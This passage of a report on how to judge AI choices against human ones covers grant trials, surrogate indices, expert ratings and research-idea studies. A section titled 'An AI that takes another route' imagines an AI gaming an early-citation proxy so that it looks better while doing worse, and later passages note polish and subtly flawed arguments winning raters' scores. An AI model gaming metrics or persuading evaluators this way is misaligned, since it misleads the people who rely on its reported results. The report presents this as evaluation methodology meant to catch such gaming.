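Results vary a lot from grant to grant, and the trial has to pick out the choosers' difference from that variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of results, a measure of how widely grants spread around the average. Let δ be the AI's true edge, meaning how much better its grants do on average. The number of grants, n, that each side (or "arm") must make follows in four steps:

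1. The average of n results varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. At the usual 5% level, researchers count a difference as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large 5% of the time.
3. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of clearing that bar when the edge is real. For that, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.8 in all.
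4. Setting δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)², or about 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

The foundation makes 40 grants a year, 20 in each arm:

| AI's true edge | Chance that a random AI grant beats a random committee grant | Grants per arm | Years of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 64% | 63 | 3 |
| 0.2σ | 56% | 393 | 20 |
| 0.1σ | 53% | 1,570 | 79 |

The last results arrive ten years after the last grant. An edge of 0.2σ would be valuable, but the foundation would need 30 years to confirm it. No AI system will stay in use that long, so the trial would be testing a policy of using whichever system is current. The formula is also optimistic for research, where a few projects may produce most of the benefit and the averages depend heavily on whether the sample includes one of them.

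Holding the lottery only where the two lists disagree is much faster. In the earlier example of 25 shared choices, an edge of 0.2σ across all 40 must come entirely from the other 15, where it amounts to 0.53σ. Detecting it takes about 56 funded projects on each side, or about seven and a half years at seven or eight per side a year. This compares only the outcomes of funded projects. To allow for what the teams would have achieved anyway, the foundation must also follow the disputed applications that lost the lottery. It must then estimate four averages instead of two, which doubles the time to about 15 years.

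### The dispute over chief executives

People's records on open-ended work are noisy too. Management researchers still disagree about how much they can infer about a chief executive from a firm's results, even though companies publish accounts every year and there are thousands of chief executives to compare.

Their usual method divides the variation in return on assets, which is profit relative to what the firm owns, among the calendar year, the industry, the firm and finally the chief executive. The chief executive's share is called the "CEO effect". Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that this method counts luck as part of the CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017) recount in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* that Fitza measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in the accounts of US firms from 1993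 to 2012, then replaced every return with a random number and ran the analysis again. The random numbers produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%, because an executive's tenure covers only a few years and averages of a few random numbers differ from one another. Subtracting the top of the range that chance produced from the 17.7% left 3.9%.

Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza's measure can never fall as an analysis adds variables, so including a separate variable for every executive will inevitably fit some noise. With a standard correction, they found an effect of 13.0% in the real accounts and zero in the random ones. With a multilevel model, which groups executives within firms and firms within industries, they found 21.8% and 0.1%. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck under more realistic assumptions about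 chance, whatever the method.

Luck that varies independently from year to year averages out fairly quickly, but a commodity boom can lift a firm's results for one executive's entire tenure, and then the accounts alone can't separate it from skill. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 5.6 years of results per executive. On their estimates, lasting differences between executives would account for roughly 70% of the variation in average results over a tenure of that length, after setting aside firm, industry and year effects, but on Fitza's view they would account for very little. The foundation's committee has far less of a track record than these executives.

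### Trials of AI advice

Some open-ended decisions produce results quickly enough for a trial. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food joints to poultry farms. A random half could use WhatsApp to question an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The other half received business training guides, which owners rarely use. The guides served as a placebo. Because both groups received something, they had similar reasons to give the researchers good news. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over the next two months and combined the two measures into one index.

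Businesses with the assistant did 0.05 standard deviations better on average (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), so the trial detected no overall effect. This estimate caps extreme results at the 99th percentile. Capping them at the 95th changes the estimate to −0.01, so its sign depends on a few very successful businesses.

The interval is still about as narrow as the formula above would give for twice the trial's 320 businesses per arm. Otis and colleagues had surveyed each business three times before the trial, so they could adjust for how well it was already doing, and they pooled the four later surveys. The foundation can't easily do the same, because a new project has no earlier results and its final result comes only once.

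The average also hid a difference between stronger and weaker businesses, which the researchers had planned to look for. In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence for the gain is weaker, since its confidence interval in the working paper just included zero.

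Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they used it differently. Weaker owners with the assistant were 11.8 percentage points more likely than weaker owners without it to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it is more tentative than the split between the two groups. If it is right, the trial measured the owners' judgment as much as the AI's, and it can't show how well the assistant would have run the businesses alone.

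A larger trial at 16 Kenyan clinics enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with an AI tool and 51 without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026). An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The randomised trial also found better decisions, but no statistically significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, which ReachMD reports as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without.

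The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients from better decisions. When only 2% of patients have a bad outcome, the sample-size formula shows that a trial this large can reliably detect a fall to about 1.2%, but not a smaller one. Detecting a fall to 1.8% would take roughly 77,000 patients per arm, and more in practice, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The clinical reference service epocrates likewise reports that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients.

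A trial with 515 start-ups randomised a broader intervention. According to Buteau's summary, 255 of the firms learned how to find places in their business where AI could help, and 260 did not. A machine-written news report, Smith's *Field Experiment with 515 Startups Provides Causal Evidence*, says that the first group used AI 44% more and earned 1.9 times the revenue. If so, teaching firms to find uses for AI raises revenue, but the gain could just as easily come from faster coding or cheaper marketing as from better decisions. People kept the final say in all three trials, as in Dane County, so the trials measured the effects of giving people AI help, which may differ from the effects of letting AI decide.

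### Predicting late results from early ones

Because clinical events are rare, epocrates suggests that future trials may need to score the process of care instead. That would mean relying on a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Surrogates shorten the wait for results and can reduce noise.

Suppose the foundation runs its trial but looks at the grants after two years instead of ten. Let W be who chose the grant (1 for the AI and 0 for the committee), S the two-year indicators, Y the ten-year result, and X facts known at the start. For S to serve as a surrogate for Y, Y must be independent of W given S and X, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. Among grants with the same starting facts and the same two-year indicators, the ten-year result must not depend on who chose them, so the chooser may affect that result only through the indicators.

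A single early indicator seldom captures the whole effect on the final result, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use older data that contain both the early indicators and the final result to estimate the average final result for each combination of indicators. They then use those estimates to predict the result of every case in the new trial, and compare the predictions between arms. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of the indicators. For example, older grants might have gained 3 points of final impact per early paper and 10 points for winning further funding. If the AI's grants average half an early paper more than the humans' and win further funding 5 percentage points more often, the AI's estimated advantage is 0.5 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 2 points.

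Estimating a trial's final results from early indicators requires comparable arms, which randomisation ensures, and Prentice's condition. Early indicators must also have the same relation to final results in the old data as in the new trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested their method for estimating long-term effects from early records on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme had assigned people at random and researchers had followed them for nine years, so it was known that training raised average employment over the whole period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the later years and tried to recover that figure, using data on 13,725 people in three other Californian locations to learn how early records predict the nine-year average.

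| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early gains were large and then faded, so taking them at face value after a year and a half would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. By then, the index was close to the true effect. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year comparison, equivalent to more than doubling the sample, because the index is unaffected by later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

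Athey and colleagues used the full data to check their conditions. Prentice's condition failed when they used three or fewer quarters of data, and held up reasonably well with more. Comparability failed even with several years of early data, though the estimate was still about right. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Predicting the nine-year average was also fairly easy, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of it. By contrast, papers published in a project's first two years may not be part of what the foundation eventually wants from it.

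Results elsewhere are mixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 200 experiments at Netflix to predict effects at 63 days. The conclusions matched those from the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that proved beneficial. The second figure is more informative, because conclusions will usually match when most changes have no effect. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long trials in development economics and found it biased downwards. On average it understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a quarter to a half of the edges that the foundation would be looking for.

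Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early indicators that have matched long-term results across many studies. Job training could supply many of these indicators, but each indicator for choosing research projects would take ten years to check.

### When the surrogate improves and patients die

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the extra beats, which served as the surrogate outcome, were suppressed in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to receive a drug or a placebo.

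The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Two years later, they still didn't know how the drugs had killed people, according to an abstract republished by the Heart Rhythm Society.

Extra beats were linked to death, and the drugs did reduce them. But the extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs evidently affected survival in some other way. Only a trial that counted deaths revealed this, because data on untreated patients could not show how the drugs affected survival.

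### An AI that takes another route

The foundation could make the same mistake with early citations. Suppose that 40% of the committee's past grants with many early citations had a lasting impact, compared with 10% of the rest. The committee's choices get many early citations 30% of the time, so 19% of them have a lasting impact. If the AI's choices get many early citations 50% of the time, a surrogate index built on the committee's record would predict lasting impact for 25% of them, a gain of six percentage points.

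Suppose the AI gets those citations by favouring crowded topics, where papers attract attention quickly and are soon forgotten. If only 20% of its highly cited grants and 10% of the rest have a lasting impact, its true rate is 15%. The index would then put the AI six points ahead of the committee, although its true rate is four points lower.

The committee could not detect this from its record. That record links early citations to lasting impact for projects that people chose, and some of their reasons for choosing them may contribute to both. A strong laboratory tends to publish early and also to do work that lasts, so early papers are partly a sign of a strong laboratory. An AI that finds quick projects at weaker laboratories gets the early papers without the strong laboratory that tends to produce lasting work. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust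 Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that hidden common causes can undermine a surrogate even if the treatment affects the final outcome only through it.

The danger is greater if the AI's developers trained it to predict early citations, or if the foundation chose it over other systems because it scored well on that measure. Both favor whatever raises early citations, even if the gain doesn't last. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a mild commercial example. Choosing target customers based on their revenue over the next one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice when the researchers checked revenue after 18 months.

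Athey and colleagues point out that Prentice's condition cannot be tested when one dataset contains the choosers and the early indicators, and another contains the early indicators and the final results. The foundation is in this position until the AI's own grants mature, but it could do a partial check sooner. It could use the committee's record to predict five-year results from two-year indicators, then see whether the AI's grants do as well as predicted. If they fall short, the ten-year prediction is probably too high as well. But a new AI system may achieve the same indicators in yet another way, and the foundation would then have to repeat the check.

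### Labels that measure something else

So far, Y has meant the result the foundation cares about, but in practice it is whatever someone recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two, using Y* for what decision makers want to know and Y for the label in the data. For example, a doctor wants to know how ill a patient is, but the database contains the cost of the patient's treatment.

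Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. Health spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as needing less help. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still made this mistake. A decision can even move the predicted measure and the need it stands for in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling people in a treatment programme may improve their health while raising their medical costs.

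They list five ways in which a label can mislead. Selective labels, selection bias, confounding and the effect of the decision on the outcome all arise because decisions influence what happens or what gets recorded. The fifth, measurement error, remains even when no decision affects the outcome, and it makes ambiguity especially hard to resolve. Checking a model's predictions of Y against new cases doesn't test whether Y represents Y*, because nobody has recorded Y*. Even a larger trial, with 1,570 grants per arm, would give the foundation a precise estimate of the wrong outcome if the label were wrong.

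The error also favours either the person or the AI, depending on the measure. Scoring both on citations favours a system trained to predict citations, which is another case of omitted payoff bias. If the label is an earlier committee's opinion of each project, it favours people who think like that committee.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, devised by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which you imagine a system that predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still worry you about using it. For example, a funder that relied on perfect citation forecasts would still overlook a method that everyone uses without citing, and it would fund many survey articles because they are cited often.

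They also suggest training a model on one label and testing it on others that experts consider reasonable. The foundation could record citations, practical use and the later careers of the scientists it funded, and compare the AI's grants with the committee's on each. If the AI's grants do better on all three, the choice of label hardly matters. If they do better on citations but worse on practical use, the verdict depends on how much each should count, and more data won't settle that. Someone who knows the field has to look at the projects and judge which were worthwhile.

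## Rating by human experts

An expert rating is a specialist's score or preference for a piece of work, given without waiting for its results. The foundation could send outside scientists all 30 applications on which its committee and the AI disagree, including those that nobody will fund, and have their ratings within weeks. The scientists could also compare a proposal with the AI's rewritten version, or two strategies that have nothing in common. But the foundation would be using opinions as a proxy for results, and it would need to know how good a proxy they are.

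Whoever organises the ratings has several choices. The raters can be generalists or people who have worked on the exact question. They can know which work came from an AI or judge it blind. They can score each piece, say from 1 to 10, or compare two pieces and pick the better one. Picking is easier and isn't affected by some raters being stricter than others, but it doesn't show whether either piece was any good. The raters can judge a proposal or wait for the finished work. They can spend half an hour on each item or several days, which largely determines how many items the organiser can have rated.

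### Two committees, the same papers

Ratings are unreliable if the raters disagree with one another, and invalid if the ratings don't correspond to the later results that matter. Reliability is much easier to check, because that takes only a second set of raters.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. The first time was in 2014, with about a tenth of the submissions, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, larger experiment, at the 2021 conference.

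| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement to expect if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |

Some of these papers were borderline. The 2021 disagreement falls to 16% if we count a decision that the organiser in charge had marked as borderline as agreeing with the next category up or down. But the committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement, because co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together also disagreed about a third of the time.

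The foundation funds 20% of its applications, which is close to the conference's acceptance rate. If the foundation's reviewing is about as noisy as the conference's, a second committee of equally good scientists would choose only about half of the 40 projects the first committee chose. The AI chooses 25 of the 40, so it agrees with the committee somewhat more than another committee might. The 15 projects that only the AI chose and the 15 that only the committee chose are not, by themselves, evidence that the AI chooses badly or that it notices things the committee misses.

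### How disagreement limits a comparison

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts. The score that reviewer j gives paper i is

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous that reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of the three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 on a ten-point scale. Once they had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion.

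These figures show how many projects the foundation's raters would have to read. Suppose k raters score each of n projects from the AI's list and n from the committee's, and each rater gets equal numbers from both, so that generosity cancels. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2(1.28 + 1.27/k)/n). As with the field trials, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a difference of half a point, that gives:

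| Raters per project | Projects per side | Ratings in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 320 |
| 3 | 107 | 642 |
| 10 | 89 | 1,780 |

Even with an unlimited number of raters, the foundation would need 81 projects per side, because the projects vary. Spreading the raters over more projects is cheaper than having them all read the same ones. With only 15 disputed projects per side and three raters each, the foundation could reliably detect only differences of 1.3 points or more, which is large on this scale.

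Adding raters also can't correct a mistake that all of them make. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree and still choose badly. This shared preference would be part of f in the equation.

Cortes and Lawrence tested the validity of the reviewers' scores by counting the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. For accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

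The near-zero correlation probably understates how much reviewers know. Nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, and such a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a poor measure of some kinds of merit. Still, reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. The foundation might therefore be able to use ratings to detect whether the AI was funding hopeless projects, but they would be much less useful for judging which of two strong lists is better.

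### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert ratings to compare AI work directly with human work. OpenAI built the benchmark, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the human answers. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

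For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its attached files, then ranked unlabelled answers from a person and from AI models. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

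In the first results, experts judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached about 74%. That figure counts ties in the AI's favour, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, shows only wins by default. OpenAI reported no human-graded results for its recent model GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes.

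Two experts who graded the same answer agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Graders choosing a winner at random would agree 50% of the time. But graders agree more easily when one side nearly always wins, and agreement was highest for the weakest models, so the agreement rate is most informative when the two sides are close.

Disagreement of this size pulls results towards an even split. Suppose there are no ties, one answer to each task is better, and every grader independently has the same chance of identifying it. To agree 71% of the time, graders must each be right about 82% of the time. If the AI's work is better on 60% of tasks, they will prefer it in only about 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 18%). With one grader per task, it would take about 460 tasks to distinguish that reliably from an even split, compared with about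 190 if graders never made mistakes.

Patwardhan and colleagues also gave other experts a set of GPT-5 answers that had lost to the human's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert thought the AI's answer was better. Experts rated the answer bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, and catastrophic in about 3%, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A win rate counts a catastrophic answer and a slightly weaker one as one loss each. If an organisation is considering letting an AI work unsupervised, that difference may matter more than the win rate.

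GDPval's tasks are also much better defined than most strategy or research work. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison on paid freelance projects. In both benchmarks, a client has already decided what needs doing, which is often the hardest decision in open-ended tasks.

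### Research ideas on paper

Choosing what to investigate is much closer to an open-ended task. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared how well people and an AI do it. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for one new idea each about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced an idea on the same topic.

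The system read related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were distinct. It ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the top ones went to the reviewers. For a third group of proposals, one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand.

To make the comparison fair, Si and colleagues had people and AI fill in the same template, with a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

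Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each. On average, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, though not significantly in every analysis. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

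The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea for the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues had half of the reviewers pick out the best and worst quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create one, so the AI ideas did look more novel to experts.

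An idea can look novel and still turn out badly, and the reviewers gave little weight to whether anyone could carry it out. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10).

### The same ideas carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers chose topics they knew and were each randomly assigned a human or an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

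| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Extra loss for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. This result is more reliable than either set of scores alone, because any tendency to judge papers more harshly than proposals would lower both groups' scores equally, and comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas.

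It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. All the differences except the one in novelty become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but this exaggerates the evidence because each project received four or five reviews. The safest conclusion is that the AI's lead disappeared.

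Differences between the people who carried out the ideas don't seem to explain the result. Those given AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113) but knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely, and gave their code the same average score. Luck may have played some part. As proposals, the 24 AI ideas in the second study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, and scores that are high by luck tend to fall when the ideas are rated again. But this could account for only about half a point of the nearly two-point drop.

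Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' written comments. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had significantly improved results. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

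Some AI proposals also included more work than anyone could do in the time available. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal called a possible major contribution. The researcher assigned to the idea replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. In total, six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human study in this way. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, so unrealistic plans for human studies were only a small part of the problem.

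The proposal scores also predicted poorly which ideas would do well. Their correlation with the later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas, depending on the measure. With about 20 ideas in each group, these figures are very imprecise, and noise in both sets of ratings would keep the correlations low even if the reviewers had some insight. Still, the results give little support for choosing research on the basis of half-hour readings.

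Both studies cover only one kind of research, which needs little equipment and gives results within weeks, and both used a model from 2024. The gap may be smaller or absent with current models. The final scores are also expert ratings, so the studies compared ratings of proposals with better-informed ratings and did not measure any lasting effect on the field.

### Proposals for strategy and policy

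Strategy papers and policy proposals are usually rated before anyone has carried them out, as the ideas in the first study were. A panel that prefers the AI's plan may be judging how good it would be if everything in it worked. Normally nobody carries out both the AI's plan and the human one, so there is no second round of ratings like the one that removed the AI's lead in research.

Asking raters directly whether a plan would work doesn't seem to be enough. Si and colleagues asked their first reviewers to score each idea's expected effectiveness, and the AI ideas' scores on that measure fell by almost 1.9 points after the experiments were run. Prediction is hard for policy experts too, since they may have to guess how an agency, a competitor or the public would respond. Raters can also give a policy proposal credit for a consultation or an independent evaluation that no department would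 pay for, much as the research proposal gained credit for its native speakers.

Some of GDPval's tasks resemble this work. A retail executive who took part described preparing revenue forecasts and competitive analyses, and in the first results the strongest models nearly matched people in government, retail and wholesale trade. This is reasonable evidence that an AI can write the briefing a manager asked for, but much weaker evidence about whether the manager should follow the advice, because the graders compared documents without seeing the results of acting on them.

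The gap between proposals and results matters less if the AI only selects, because the committee and the AI then choose among the same 200 applications, all written by people. The comparison is riskier if the AI rewrites applications, since it may make them more impressive on paper without improving the research. The same could happen if applicants use AI to write their proposals, whoever does the selecting.

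An organisation can sometimes afford a small version of the second study. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 a project before computing costs. Each review cost another $50. The foundation could pay for three-month pilots of its 30 disputed projects and have blind raters judge the results. Some work, such as a vaccine trial or a change in interest rates, can't be piloted this way. Raters who see a pilot's results can also show outcome bias by marking down a sensible plan that failed through bad luck.

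### Grading by the people who know the question best

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used far fewer cases and much better-informed raters. In their "shadow evaluation", an AI agent gets the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the agent's answer.

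They ran two of these evaluations on papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access.

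The agents read the literature, debugged their equipment and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their opening hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ones. But the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and had stuck with weaker ones. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting the shift from the model's inner workings, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "proof by example".

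Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this design. The sample is only two papers. The raters knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own method for the same question, so they may have marked down the AI's approach just for differing from theirs. The team also chose the questions and interpreted the agents' logs, and some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

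The study also had no human control group. Nobody gave a researcher the same six days or asked independent raters to score the original papers on the same form. Given how often NeurIPS committees disagree, one of those originals might well be rejected too. The evaluations therefore show that the agents fell short of a standard, but not how they compared with a person working under the same conditions.

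Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. The agents' papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. AI reviewers, which had no method of their own to defend and saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same objections. The team saw many of the same failings when it reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It couldn't try Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

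### Polish, familiarity and hidden errors

Raters can mistake polish for substance. In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude had the higher overall score. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a prompt that mostly told it to check how its files looked, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Good formatting is useful to clients, so an expert has some reason to reward it, but a manager would be wrong to read the score as a measure of judgment. Rewriting everything in one style helps, but in Si and colleagues' study the AI proposals still averaged about 1,190 words, compared with 900 for the human ones, and raters may have mistaken the extra detail for extra thought.

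Raters may also prefer what they already know. The authors in the shadow evaluations had an obvious reason to, and scientists trained in the same tradition as the foundation's committee may favour its list without realising it. The evidence for this is more mixed, since the reviewers of the research proposals gave higher overall scores to ideas they found novel. If raters do have this preference, a larger panel from the same tradition would only make the foundation more confident in the wrong answer. Cortes and Lawrence argue for tolerating some inconsistency because committees that all make the same mistake will reject the same kind of paper every time.

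The hardest errors to deal with are those a rater can't see. The reviewers in the first study by Si and colleagues were qualified but still missed problems that became plain once someone ran the experiments. As AI systems take on work beyond their raters' knowledge, a persuasive argument with a subtle flaw may get the same score as a sound one. Raters may also score an unusual choice too low if there is a good reason for it that they don't follow.

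There is some support for the common reply that these faults come from hurried rating, and that longer and better-informed grading would catch more. Reviewers of research proposals agreed 56% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time at NeurIPS in 2021 and 72% at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2024. The paper reviewers had results to look at, which may matter more than extra time. In the shadow evaluations, the authors could explain in detail why an experiment failed to answer the question, which blind reviewers with a few hours might not have known.

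But in-depth readings take a lot of specialists' time. A hundred hours is enough for about 190 readings at the pace of the proposal reviewers, 55 at the pace of GDPval's graders, or four that take three working days each. Many short readings would be the better use of that time if raters made only random errors, but a poor use if the short readings share a bias, as they seem to have done in favour of AI research ideas.

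The foundation could get quick ratings of all 30 disputed projects, then pay for a thorough assessment of a few drawn at random from each list. If the AI's list scores higher in the quick ratings but not in the thorough ones, the foundation should distrust the quick ones. A handful of projects would reveal only a large shift, so the foundation would have to pool several years of projects to detect a smaller one.

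Giving experts more time to grade won't remove their preference for what is familiar, and it may make blinding harder. The scientists best able to judge a specialised proposal are often the applicant's collaborators or rivals, who will soon recognise whose work it is.

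## Rubrics and AI graders

Expert rating takes more skilled time than most organisations can spare. Developers want to score a system again after each change, and training it can take many thousands of scores. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges give only a quick verdict on each freelance project, but testing one AI system still takes them more than 130 hours.

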